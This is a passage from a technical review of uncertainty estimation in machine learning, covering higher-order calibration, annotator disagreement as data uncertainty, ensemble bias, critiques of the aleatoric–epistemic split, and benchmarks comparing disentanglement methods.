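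As with ordinary calibration, the guarantee holds only on average, so the estimate can be wrong for every input. For example, a predictor could output the same collection for every image, made up of all the true label distributions in the dataset. It would be perfectly calibrated but could not rank any two images. Higher-order calibration therefore needs a second check that the estimates differ between clear and ambiguous images.

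Nobody observes the true distributions, so Ahdritz and colleagues use k independent labels per input and record the share that each class gets. A predictor is kth-order calibrated if it predicts the right frequencies for these shares. With k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, and with k = 2 it is the property that Johnson and colleagues use. As k grows, it approaches full higher-order calibration, and the remaining gap is at most the number of classes divided by 2√k. For ten classes, a bound of 0.1 requires 2,500 labels per input.

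Two labels per input are enough to estimate data uncertainty when it is measured by variance, because the variance of a yes-or-no label, p(1 − p), depends only on p and p². Estimating entropy takes more labels. Suppose that in one group of inputs the true probability is 0.1 for half the inputs and 0.9 for the other half, and in a second group it is 0 for 32% of inputs, 0.5 for 36% and 1 for 32%. In both groups, two labels match 82% of the time and three labels all match 73% of the time, but the average entropy is 0.469 bits in the first group and 0.36 bits in the second. The groups can be distinguished only with a fourth label, because all four labels match 65.6% of the time in the first group and 68.5% in the second.

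Ahdritz and colleagues trained an ordinary network with one label per image and sorted the images into up to 100 groups by the network's top label and its probability. They then collected k labels for each image in a calibration set and replaced the network's output for each group with the share of each label in that group. The table gives the average error in estimated data uncertainty on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, which has about 36,000 photographs of faces, each with ten labels for the emotion shown.

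| Labels per calibration image | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.349 |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.041 |

With 50 labels, the CIFAR-10H error fell to 0.026. An ensemble of eight networks, each trained with one label per image, had an error of 0.308, about the same as calibration with two labels. The size of these errors is hard to interpret because the paper gives the mean true data uncertainty as 0.17. A method that always estimated zero would therefore have an error of only 0.17 if every image counted equally. The reported averages probably give extra weight to small groups with a lot of disagreement.

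The errors are large for small k partly because the method computes entropy directly from the observed label shares. For an image that is truly 50/50, two labels agree half the time, giving an estimate of zero, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits instead of 1. With ten labels, the average is 0.92 bits. This bias also affects the FER+ results, because the ten labels there also define the "true" uncertainty. The low error with ten labels shows that the estimate matches the disagreement observed among these annotators, which may be lower than the disagreement in a larger pool.

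### What annotator disagreement measures

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues made CIFAR-10H by collecting 511,400 judgments from 2,571 people on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 (*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, 2019). Each image has between 47 and 63 labels. About every twentieth trial showed an obvious image as an attention check, and the researchers excluded 14 people who failed too many of these checks.

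Most of the images are easy to label, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) assigns more than 80% of them an uncertainty score below 0.1. It also reports that as classifiers become more accurate, their remaining errors tend to be on images that people disagree about more.

Whether this disagreement is data uncertainty depends on what the label means. If the task is to predict what a random annotator will say, as in the test by Johnson and colleagues, the share of annotators choosing each label is by definition an estimate of that label's true probability. If the task is to name the object shown, the share is only a proxy for that probability. Suppose readers split evenly between 4 and 9 on a handwritten shape, but people who write that shape mean 4 nine times in ten. The readers' labels have an entropy of 1 bit, while the data uncertainty about the writer's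 digit is 0.469 bits.

Agreement can also mislead, because if a blurred deer looks like a horse to everyone, fifty annotators will give the same wrong label. Careless answers can make a clear image look ambiguous. If 5% of answers are random clicks among ten labels, the labels for a clear image have an entropy of about 0.41 bits. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are only 32 pixels wide, which makes people disagree more. A sharper photograph of the same animal would remove much of that disagreement, so it is data uncertainty only for a classifier that has to work with the small image.

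*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a network can estimate human disagreement without training on it. The system reads a text, predicts several simple attributes, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and computes the final label from these. It estimates model uncertainty from the variance across the outputs of five small prediction heads on a frozen language model. A separate output estimates data uncertainty. On the restaurant reviews, this output learns to predict how often annotators answered "unknown" for an attribute. The table shows how well different versions of this estimate matched the annotators on new reviews.

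| How the system estimates data uncertainty | Correlation with the rate of "unknown" answers |
|---|---|
| No separate output | 0.356 |
| Output trained on entropy, without annotator disagreement | 0.412 |
| Output that learns a noise level from ordinary labels | 0.523 |
| Output trained on annotators' answers | 0.785 |

An ordinary deep ensemble reached 0.345. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that ensemble disagreement cannot replace training on human disagreement. The gap is large, but the comparison favours direct training because the best version was trained on the same quantity that the test measures. The rate of "unknown" answers is also an odd measure of disagreement. If a review never mentions noise and every annotator answers "unknown", the rate is 100% even though they all agree. The advantage was smaller on two other datasets. The best correlation for emotions in online comments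 was 0.198 with this training and 0.118 without it. For hate speech, it was 0.463 with the training and 0.271 without it.

The correlation between the heads' variance and the system's errors stayed between 0.279 and 0.287 in all four versions, so learning what people disagree about neither helped nor harmed the estimate of model uncertainty. Johnson and colleagues get more information from their labels by keeping each pair together, which lets them measure how far the network's predictions are from the truth.

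### Cost and independence

Peterson and colleagues paid each participant $1.50 to label 200 images, so 51 labels cost about 38 cents per image. Fifty radiologists' opinions on a scan would cost far more. Some labels cannot be repeated at all, and Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, which happen once per patient. Repeated labels are cheap, however, when they are sampled from a large model that a smaller one is being trained to imitate.

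Only some training images need a second label. The method that recalibrates a finished network used repeated labels for only 5,000 images on CIFAR-10H. For yes-or-no labels, however, the proof by Ahdritz and colleagues requires about 74,000 pairs of labels per group to estimate data uncertainty to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, on a scale where a fair coin scores 1. That bound is very cautious because it guarantees stronger calibration than this estimate needs. Data uncertainty on this scale equals twice the share of pairs whose two labels differ, and about 400 pairs are enough to estimate it with the same precision.

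Repeated labels can also improve predictions. When Peterson and colleagues trained networks on the share of labels each class received for an image, instead of one label per image, the average log loss on other CIFAR-10 images fell from 0.7 to 0.5. They did not test whether spending the same money on labels for new images would have helped more. Ahdritz and colleagues list this trade-off as an open question.

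All these calculations assume that, for a given image, one label carries no information about the other. Suppose every scan is truly 50/50, but the second doctor sees the first doctor's answer and copies it 40% of the time. The two labels then match 70% of the time instead of 50%, and V is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.1 instead of zero. The copying makes data uncertainty look like model uncertainty, and more training would not remove this effect.

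Annotators who never communicate can still make the same mistakes. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) models this by letting similar experts share a source of random variation. Two doctors from the same hospital may agree more often than two doctors chosen at random, so always pairing colleagues would inflate the estimate of model uncertainty. Choosing both at random from a large pool avoids this if the aim is to predict the pool's opinions, but it does not help with mistakes that the whole pool makes.

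## What disagreement between networks leaves out

Networks can share a mistake, just as a pool of annotators can. Suppose three networks with the same architecture, training data and training method give the hairless cat "cat" probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, because each has learned that cats have fur. They nearly agree, and all three are badly wrong. If p is the true probability of a label, the members' errors split as follows:

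average squared error = (p̄ − p)² + variance of the members' probabilities

For the cat, p is 1 and the average prediction p̄ is 0.2, so the error of 0.647 splits into 0.640 from the average prediction and 0.007 from disagreement. Disagreement makes up about 1% of the error. Comparing the members with one another cannot reveal the rest, because it depends on p.

Some of the error the networks share may come from the particular training set, in which case networks trained on a fresh sample would not repeat it. In statistics, bias is the part that would remain after averaging over all possible training sets and random seeds.

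### Bias that passes for noise

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual estimates of model uncertainty are incomplete because they omit bias. Bias can arise because a family of models may not contain the true function, but this concerns them less for neural networks, which can approximate almost any function. They worry more about bias from regularisation, such as weight decay or early stopping, which training on limited data always needs. Regularisation makes networks vary less from one training run to the next and pulls them all in the same direction, so it can lower the measured uncertainty while increasing the bias.

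Bias also inflates the estimate of data uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues show this for networks that predict a number and a noise level. Let f(x) be the true average at input x, f̂(x) the network's prediction and σ²(x) the true noise variance. Training fits the noise estimate to the squared distances between labels and predictions, so on average

estimated noise variance = (f(x) − f̂(x))² + σ²(x)

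If the true noise variance is 0.01 and the prediction is off by 0.5, the estimated noise variance is 0.01 + 0.5² = 0.26. When every network in the ensemble makes the same mistake, disagreement is zero and the whole 0.26 counts as data uncertainty. Classifiers can fail in the same way. When a network outputs 50% for X-rays on which all doctors agree, its inability to tell the scans apart counts as data uncertainty.

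The main simulation by Jiménez and colleagues has one input between 0 and 1. The target oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left of this range, and is smooth and noisy on the right. A deep ensemble failed to fit the oscillations. It estimated high noise on the left, and its networks disagreed little there. To measure how much variation the ensemble missed, the researchers drew 20 new datasets and trained ten networks on each. The table gives averages over the whole test range for training sets of 100 and 500 examples. All errors are distances from the true value.

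| Method | Variance of predictions (100, 500) | Bias (100, 500) | Error in noise level (100, 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 datasets, ten networks each | 0.041, 0.013 | 0.084, 0.044 | 0.248, 0.076 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007, 0.004 | 0.147, 0.100 | 0.235, 0.122 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006, 0.003 | 0.125, 0.085 | 0.239, 0.131 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009, 0.008 | 0.190, 0.119 | 0.334, 0.163 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211, 0.487 | 0.133, 0.115 | 0.800, 0.187 |

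Jiménez and colleagues point out that bias is often larger than the estimate of model uncertainty. But that estimate is a variance, which is a squared quantity, so the two columns have different units. With 100 examples, the deep ensemble's variance of 0.007 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.08. Its bias of 0.147 is still larger, but the gap is smaller than it looks in the table. For the networks trained on 20 datasets, the standard deviation of about 0.20 is larger than the bias of 0.084. Bias seems to matter most on the left of the range, which an overall average hides.

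The ensemble's variance is only 17% to 31% of the variance across datasets and seeds. The ensemble doesn't vary the dataset, but that can't explain all of the gap, because training randomness contributed more variance than data sampling at almost every point. Training length may account for some of the rest, since the networks in the first row all trained for 500 passes through the data, whereas some of the ensembles trained for 50 or 250.

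Disagreement left out less of the variance in a second experiment, on the durations of New York taxi trips. Jiménez and colleagues split 1.2 million trips into 100 separate training sets and trained five networks on each. The total variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from training randomness. A deep ensemble trained on one set's worth of data had a variance of 0.0083, or 64% of the total and 86% of the part from training randomness. Jain and Bates found similar shares for classifiers.

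The ensemble's average noise estimate was also very close to the reference value, at 0.1222 compared with 0.1218. This is a weak test of whether bias inflates the estimate, because the reference value came from similar networks trained on all the trips, which may share the same bias. The gap between the two values was larger on trips where the model was more wrong.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking bias separately, with held-out labels or expert knowledge, and treating estimates of model uncertainty as lower bounds. The bias check works only where someone has labels, so it would not help with hairless cats if the held-out photographs show none. Some methods' estimates cannot safely be treated as lower bounds. In the paper's simulation with 100 examples, the Laplace approximation gave about a hundred times the variance of the networks trained on 20 datasets.

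### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot remove

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) argues that the usual measure of model uncertainty contradicts its usual definition. This challenges the assumption, made so far in this section, that disagreement is an incomplete estimate of a well-defined quantity.

The argument rests on a small example with two regions of inputs, A and B. In region A, every label is a separate fair coin flip. In region B, a hidden coin J, flipped once in advance, sets every label to the same value, 0 or 1. All the training examples come from region A, and the system has to predict a label in region B.

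The best prediction is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who knew J could predict the label with certainty, so the average entropy over the two possible values of J is zero, and the mutual information between the label and J is 1 bit. One example from region B would reduce the mutual information to zero, but a million more from region A would leave it unchanged because they carry no information about J.

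The whole bit is model uncertainty under the mutual information measure, but none of it is if model uncertainty is defined as the part that vanishes with more training data. It would then have to be data uncertainty, which makes little sense because one label can remove it. Young concludes that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both the measure and the definition. In a related practical case, Kendall and Gal trained on four times as many road scenes without lowering their epistemic estimate for indoor scenes.

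Young proposes dividing uncertainty into three kinds instead of two:

| Kind | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | A shape that writers use equally often for 4 and 9 | No number of labels |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | A breed of cat that appears now and then in the training photographs | More photographs from the same source |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | A hairless cat, when the source contains only furry ones | Photographs from another source |

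The last two rows are clearly distinct only in theory. If one training example in a thousand comes from region B, the chance of having seen none after n examples is 0.999ⁿ, so this is also the average number of bits that remain. That average is 0.90 after 100 examples, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.007 after 5,000. Young proves similar bounds for noisy labels. More data from the same source eventually helps if the source ever reaches region B, but the first hundred examples remove only about a tenth of a bit on average.

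One reply is that "reducible" only ever meant reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same. Young answers that this concedes the point, because whether uncertainty is reducible then depends on which data someone can collect. Young also argues that researchers use the stricter definition in practice, whatever they say they believe. They validate estimates of reducible uncertainty by showing that these fall as the dataset grows, and the formula for deep evidential regression, a widely used method, has this decline built in.

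The criticism applies less well to active learning that chooses individual inputs. A system that scores candidates by mutual information would score inputs from region A at zero and inputs from region B at 1 bit, so it would request a label from region B, which is the one it needs. It would fail only if the candidate pool had no inputs from region B, or if its operators responded to high uncertainty by drawing more random examples from the usual source.

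### When an observation raises the measure

Young also derives how much any new observation Z reduces the uncertainty about a target label Y. On average, the reduction is

I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y)

The first term is the information Z gives about J, and the second is the information Z would still give about J if Y were known. For an observation from region B, the first term is 1 bit and the second is zero. For an observation from region A, both are zero.

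The second term can also be the larger one. Suppose J and Y are independent fair coin flips, and Z reveals only whether they match. Without Z, knowing J does not help to predict Y, so their mutual information is zero. Given Z, J determines Y, so their mutual information is 1 bit. The total uncertainty about Y is 1 bit in both cases, but observing Z moves all of it from the data part to the model part.

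Young finds the same effect with training data in a curve-fitting problem. Two types of function behave identically between −3 and 3, where all the observations lie, but one varies more widely outside that range. As the number of observations rose from 2 to 32, the mutual information between the type of function and the value at 4 rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. Young describes this as a case where in-distribution data increases epistemic uncertainty.

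This result is compatible with the proof by Fellaji and colleagues that, under exact Bayesian inference, a new label never raises the mutual information on average, because the two results concern uncertainty about different things. Fellaji and colleagues count everything unknown that affects the label. In Young's curve-fitting problem, J specifies only the type of function, so uncertainty about which function of that type is the true one counts as data uncertainty. Data uncertainty shrinks faster than the total, so the part due to J grows. If the measure covered the whole function, it could not rise on average. The result therefore shows a risk of measuring uncertainty in only part of a model. It does not show that more data can leave a learner knowing less.

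Young turns the result into a statistical test. If the observations cannot reveal J, the mutual information should never fall as they accumulate, so a significant fall shows that they can reveal it. The test reported a fall in all ten runs on functions whose type the data could reveal, and in none of the ten runs on functions whose type the data could not. The test requires knowing all the candidate types in advance, and the absence of a fall is inconclusive, because distinguishing the types may just take more data. Applying the test to an ordinary trained network would first require a trustworthy estimate of the mutual information.

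### Two results about ensembles

Young's case against using ensembles for that estimate consists of two theorems, which apply to different kinds of training.

The first concerns networks that take a small dataset as input and predict a further label. Developers train them on a very large number of tasks, each with its own small dataset, and language models that pick up a task from examples in the prompt work in a similar way. The theorem assumes that

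- the network can represent the best possible prediction given its input, and no other prediction achieves as low an average loss;
- with enough training, almost every random start leads to that prediction;
- the measure of disagreement changes smoothly with the predictions and is zero when they are identical.

Disagreement among the members then shrinks to zero as training continues, no matter how uncertain the task remains. Young tested this with a noisy version of the two regions, where labels in region B match J 90% of the time. The two possible values of J give label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the mutual information is 0.368 nats, or 0.531 bits. Each network received twelve labels from region A and predicted one from region B, with a new J for every task.

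Ensembles of eight small networks had a mutual information score of 0.231 nats after ten training steps and 0.00035 nats after 30,000. An ensemble drawn from the Bayesian posterior would have kept the score near 0.368 nats, with about half its members predicting 0.9 and the other half 0.1. Trained networks all learn to predict 50/50 instead, because that prediction has the lowest average loss.

Whether this agreement is a mistake depends on what the user wants to know. Across all the tasks, a label from region B equals 1 half the time, whatever the twelve labels from region A are. The networks have learned that frequency correctly and would pass any check of their calibration. But a user who faces a single task with a fixed J wants to know the label probability in that task. One more observation from region B would help to estimate it, and the networks' agreement doesn't show this.

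The theorem does not apply directly to an ordinary deep ensemble, whose members all learn from one fixed dataset. The members may well converge on one prediction where training examples are plentiful, but that prediction is likely to be close to the truth. The first assumption fails where there are no examples, because the training loss does not determine a single prediction there.

Young's second theorem covers the case where many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. It assumes a linear model with more weights than training examples, labels without noise, squared error, and gradient descent in very small steps from random starting weights with standard deviation α. Training changes only the combinations of weights that the examples constrain. Let r(x) be the length of the part of an input x that lies in directions no training example has. The members' predictions then have variance

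α² r(x)²

If the prior gives the weights a standard deviation of τ, the Bayesian variance is τ² r(x)². The ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times this, so its error depends on the programmer's choice of α. Young checked this with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 ensemble members, keeping τ at 1 and raising α from about 0.03 to 10. The measured variance followed the formula with a typical error of 1.9%. It rose from roughly a thousandth of the correct value to a hundred times it, and was right only when α equalled τ.

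Young writes that the true uncertainty does not appear in the formula for disagreement. But in this linear model the factor (α/τ)² is the same for every input, so the ensemble ranks inputs exactly as a Bayesian would. Active learning and out-of-distribution detection need only that ranking, so they would work as well with these scores as with the correct values, even though the size of the scores is meaningless here. The ranking could be wrong if the right prior let some weights vary more than others.

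The second theorem is the closer match to deep ensembles. In the earlier classifier example, the same mechanism kept the weight w₂ for bare skin at its starting value throughout training. Deep networks differ from the linear model because their layers change together during training and developers usually add weight decay or stop training early. Young suggests that practical ensembles fall between the two theorems, which is plausible, but neither theorem proves it.

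### Giving each member its own prior

One remedy for an arbitrary starting scale is to choose the scale deliberately. In the linear model, setting α equal to τ makes each trained member an exact draw from the Bayesian posterior. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) developed a version of this idea for deep networks, called randomised prior functions. Each member is the sum of a trained network and a second network whose random weights stay fixed. The second network supplies the member's prediction wherever the training data don't constrain it.

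The fixed part matters because weight decay cannot remove it. In the earlier example, weight decay erased the members' disagreement about hairless cats. Suppose instead that each member's weight for bare skin is w₂ + r₂, where r₂ is fixed at 2.2 in one member and −2.2 in the other. Weight decay still shrinks w₂ to zero, but r₂ stays, so the members assign "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the hairless cat. If photographs of hairless cats are later added to the training data, training can adjust w₂ to offset r₂ so that both members predict "cat".

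Someone still has to choose the scale of r₂. With values of 0.22 and −0.22, the probabilities would be 0.55 and 0.45, and the mutual information would fall from 0.531 bits to 0.009. Prior functions make this choice explicit and keep training from changing it, but they don't show which scale is right. They also wouldn't prevent the collapse in Young's first theorem. Those networks are trained on labels from region B in every task, so each could learn to cancel its fixed prior function and predict 50/50 again.

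### Other revisions

Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more ideas than two words can cover. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) summarises their alternative, which starts from a decision and a loss. Uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that any decision can achieve under the model's predictions. The epistemic part is how much this loss is expected to fall after collecting data according to a specified plan. In Young's example, the epistemic part would be 0 bits for a plan to collect more labels from region A and 1 bit for a plan to collect one label from region B. The definition therefore includes the choice of which data to collect, which Young says the usual definition leaves out. How well the model predicts and how much the labels vary in reality are separate questions that need outside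 data to answer.

The ICLR article by Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) discusses conflicting definitions. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a calibration method for ensembles of classifiers, loosely responds to it by emphasising what the definitions have in common.

Alamri and colleagues think that the category depends on what the user plans to deploy. They start from the loss that the true probabilities p would incur if the members' predictions generated the labels, which splits into three parts:

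average loss = KL(p̄‖p) + mutual information + average entropy

If the members output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) and the truth is (0.9, 0.1), this gives 1.737 = 0.737 + 0.531 + 0.469 bits. A user who will deploy one of the two members but has not decided which should count the 0.531 bits of disagreement as model uncertainty. A user who will deploy their average has a single predictor that outputs (0.5, 0.5). Its entropy of 1 bit, which researchers conventionally call aleatoric, now includes the disagreement. The total loss is the same in both cases. In an analysis that averages over possible training sets, disagreement among the members of a deployed ensemble counts as useful diversity.

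The same quantity can play different roles, but that is a doubtful reason to relabel the disagreement. After deploying the networks' average prediction, we still don't know whether the true probability is 0.9 or 0.1, so the expected loss from not knowing remains.

Alamri and colleagues also answer the complaint that disagreement omits bias. They treat KL(p̄‖p), the 0.737 bits in the example, as a comparison with the truth rather than as uncertainty, so they expect uncertainty estimates to miss it. Jiménez and colleagues count bias as model uncertainty and consider leaving it out a failure. The two groups mostly disagree about what to call uncertainty, since both accept that this term depends on the truth and can't be computed from the members' predictions alone.

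### The case for keeping two kinds

The best way to defend the two-way distinction is to stop defining it by reducibility. *JUCAL* describes data uncertainty as what someone who knew the true label probabilities perfectly would still face, and all other uncertainty as model uncertainty. By this definition, the whole bit in Young's example is model uncertainty, because the true probability in region B is either 0 or 1 and nobody knows which. Which data would remove that uncertainty is a separate question. Young's three kinds answer it by dividing model uncertainty in two, without changing the boundary with data uncertainty.

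Shared bias also fits this definition. The three networks that mistake a hairless cat for a dog are wrong about its true label probabilities, so their error counts as model uncertainty even though they barely disagree. The flaw is in the estimate rather than in the distinction between model and data uncertainty. Alamri and colleagues report that Sale, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) defend the distinction along similar lines, blaming its difficulties on the limits of current mathematical frameworks.

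Despite these objections, the distinction is also useful in practice. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) explains that analysts carry aleatory uncertainty into their results as a probability distribution, and reduce epistemic uncertainty by gathering information or improving the model. Analysts should therefore carry forward the uncertainty about the ambiguous digit and try to reduce the uncertainty about the hairless cat, even before anyone knows where to find better data.

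The defence requires the true label probabilities to be well defined. Like Hüllermeier and Waegeman, *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) accepts the distinction between model and data uncertainty only within a stated model. Young's trained ensembles show why, since 50/50 is the true probability across all tasks but is wrong within any single task. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) objects that "aleatoric" covers both randomness that a more detailed model could explain, as with a die roll, and randomness that is part of a fundamental physical theory. This rarely matters for a classifier with fixed inputs, because neither kind of randomness can be removed.

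A harder case is a bird shown to a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog". Neither label is right, so there are no true label probabilities to be uncertain about. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* adds a third kind of uncertainty, ontological uncertainty, about whether the categories and variables are adequate. Disagreement between networks that share a list of labels cannot express this uncertainty, because each network has to divide all its probability between "cat" and "dog".

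## Whether the two estimates measure different things

People who disagree about how to define the two kinds of uncertainty can still agree on how to test the estimates. Suppose someone gives every rabbit in a training set of animal photographs a random label. The label of a new rabbit is now unpredictable, so the data estimate for rabbits should rise and the model estimate should stay about the same. Deleting every rabbit from the training set instead should raise only the model estimate. If both estimates rise in both cases, a user can't tell from them whether to clean the labels or collect more photographs.

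Some correlation between the two estimates is legitimate, because ambiguous images may also be rare in the training set, which gives a network little chance to learn about them. Noise also makes probabilities harder to learn. After 100 labels, an estimated frequency has a standard error of 0.05 if the true probability is 0.5, but only 0.01 if it is 0.99. Noise should matter less for the mutual information score, because log loss penalizes an error of a given size less when the true probability is near 50%. By the large-sample rule of Jain and Bates, the score for a yes-or-no label is about 1/(2n) nats when its frequency is estimated from n labels, whatever the true probability.

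If the two estimates are almost perfectly correlated, however, they rank the images in nearly the same order, so the images with the highest model estimates also tend to have the highest data estimates. An active learner that uses the model estimate would then keep requesting labels for ambiguous digits, which splitting the total uncertainty was supposed to prevent.

### The ImageNet benchmark

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) is the largest test of this kind and compares 19 methods. Twelve of them produce a range of label probabilities for each image, so the entropy formula can split their uncertainty. These include deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, several heads on a shared trunk, the Laplace approximation, and evidential networks, which output a distribution over label probabilities directly. The other seven, such as an ordinary single network,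 have no members to compare.

For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 50 passes through the data and ran each method with five random seeds. For CIFAR-10, they trained Wide ResNets from scratch. They measured the rank correlation between average entropy and mutual information, which is 1 if the two scores put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On ImageNet, the correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for every method except heads on a shared trunk. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) later cited the range as 0.8 to 0.999. The upper end seems to come from CIFAR-10, where an evidential network reached 0.9993.

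To find out how much correlation is unavoidable, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the networks' disagreement with the entropy of labels from several human annotators. This rank correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, so they attribute the rest of the correlation between the two estimates to the formula. The unavoidable part could be larger than they suggest, because annotator disagreement is a noisy measure with many ties. On ImageNet, even the methods' best scores for predicting annotator disagreement were mostly only 0.37 to 0.46. If a perfect estimate of data uncertainty had a correlation of 0.6 with annotator disagreement, a model estimate with a correlation of 0.45 could have a correlation of about 0.45/0.6 = 0.75 with the true data uncertainty. However, the model estimates in this comparison may contain some data uncertainty, which would make the unavoidable part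 look too large.

Testing each estimate on the task meant for the other gives more direct evidence. On ImageNet, mutual information predicted annotator disagreement notably well, although average entropy is the estimate meant to capture it. Average entropy was almost always better than mutual information at telling corrupted images from clean ones, although this task was meant for mutual information. Blur and noise remove information from an image and so should raise its data uncertainty too, which makes the corruption results less surprising. For images of unfamiliar objects, Schweighofer and colleagues found that mutual information did better when the members were separate networks.

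The benchmark also compared the methods to find the best one for each purpose. For most tasks, each method used whichever of up to fourteen scores worked best for it. The table gives the ImageNet results.

| Task | Strongest methods | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Telling mildly corrupted images from clean ones | Mahalanobis distance | Deep Deterministic Uncertainty came last (AUROC 0.675) |
| Predicting annotator disagreement | No clear winner | Mahalanobis distance had almost no correlation with it |
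| Telling wrong predictions from right ones | Two evidential networks | Most others were within 0.014 of a single network |
| Accuracy after rejecting uncertain images | Almost no difference | All but Mahalanobis distance scored above 0.91 |
| Calibration | Laplace approximation, temperature scaling | Both use extra validation data |

The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average. It won partly because it was the only method that learned from corrupted images, and those images had the same severity of corruption as the test images. With slightly stronger corruption, deep ensembles and shared-trunk heads overtook it. Rankings also changed between datasets, with a rank correlation below 0.5 between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 on nine of thirteen measures.

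Mucsányi and colleagues tuned each method's learning rate and weight decay to distinguish wrong predictions from right ones, which may have worked against separating the two estimates. Both kinds of uncertainty cause errors, so this tuning does not favor settings that keep them apart.

### Two estimates from one set of scores

Mucsányi and colleagues suspect that the estimates move together because the formula computes both from the same class scores. A small example supports this. Suppose two members compute a score for "cat" as in the earlier examples, their scores always differ by 2, and only their average changes from image to image.

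| Members' scores | Members' probabilities | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 0.731, 0.269 | 0.840 | 0.160 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.953, 0.731 | 0.558 | 0.072 |
| 5 and 3 | 0.993, 0.953 | 0.167 | 0.013 |

The rank correlation is 1, although the members' scores are equally far apart in every row. Softmax squeezes probabilities together near 0 and 1, so both estimates fall as the average prediction becomes more confident. Most test images get confident predictions, so this effect could account for much of the correlation in the benchmark.

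The difference between the two rows is not necessarily an error. If one of the two members is right, not knowing which one adds less log loss in the bottom row than in the top row. A high correlation across one set of test images is therefore weaker evidence against the formula than it first appears. A better test is to change one source of uncertainty while holding the other fixed.

Mucsányi and colleagues ran such a test in an appendix to the benchmark. They trained on 10%, 50% or all of the CIFAR-10 training images and averaged each estimate over the same test images, so the true data uncertainty did not change.

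| Method | Data estimate, 10% of images | Data estimate, all images | Model estimate, 10% of images | Model estimate, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.235 | 0.084 | 0.161 | 0.037 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.209 | 0.055 | 0.103 | 0.037 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.272 | 0.107 | 0.181 | 0.070 |
| Heads on a shared trunk | 0.228 | 0.076 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The model estimates fall as they should, but the data estimates fall too. The fall in the data estimate accounts for 55% of the drop in total uncertainty for the deep ensemble, 70% for dropout, and 99% for heads on a shared trunk. Wimmer and colleagues had seen the same pattern, which arises when members trained on too few images give vague predictions.

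The table also shows that methods trained on the same images divide uncertainty very differently. With all the images, the model part makes up 31% of the total for the deep ensemble, 40% for dropout and the Laplace approximation, and almost nothing for heads on a shared trunk. These percentages depend more on how each method produces its members than on CIFAR-10.

### An earlier comparison

*A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori, 2022) had already reported that methods disagree mostly about model uncertainty. It compared dropout, an ensemble of five networks, DropConnect (which switches off random weights instead of units) and Flipout (which draws weights from a learned bell curve). Each network predicted a mean and a variance for its class scores. The paper used the average of the variances to estimate data uncertainty and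 the variance of the means to estimate model uncertainty.

They trained on FER+, the face photographs with ten emotion labels each, and examined the five test images with the most annotator disagreement. The data estimates were mostly similar to the annotators' answers, while the model estimates differed more from method to method. Five images is a small sample. The training also partly explains the result, because the networks learned directly from the share of annotators who chose each emotion. This gave every method the same target for data uncertainty but no target for model uncertainty.

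Flipout's estimate of model uncertainty was zero on all five images. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori blame the way Flipout reduces variance during training. A more likely cause is that they switched off its prior. The prior normally keeps the bell curves wide, and without it, training can lower the loss by shrinking them towards single values.

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori also fitted a wavy curve whose noise grows steadily with the input. They trained the networks on inputs from 0 to 10 and tested them on inputs up to 15. Beyond 10, the ensemble and Flipout predicted a constant noise level, although the true noise kept growing. Dropout and DropConnect predicted too much model uncertainty where training data were plentiful. They conclude that ensembles separate the two kinds of uncertainty best overall, but that no estimate of data uncertainty is reliable outside the training range. The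 second conclusion is hard to avoid, because networks have to learn the noise level from data too.

### Correlation as a yardstick

Later papers have used the correlation between the two estimates as a measure of success. *HybridFlow* (2025), which proposes a single model for predicting numbers, treats correlations near zero as evidence of separation. Low correlation is not enough, because a random number is also uncorrelated with average entropy but measures neither kind of uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore also require each estimate to closely track the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure.

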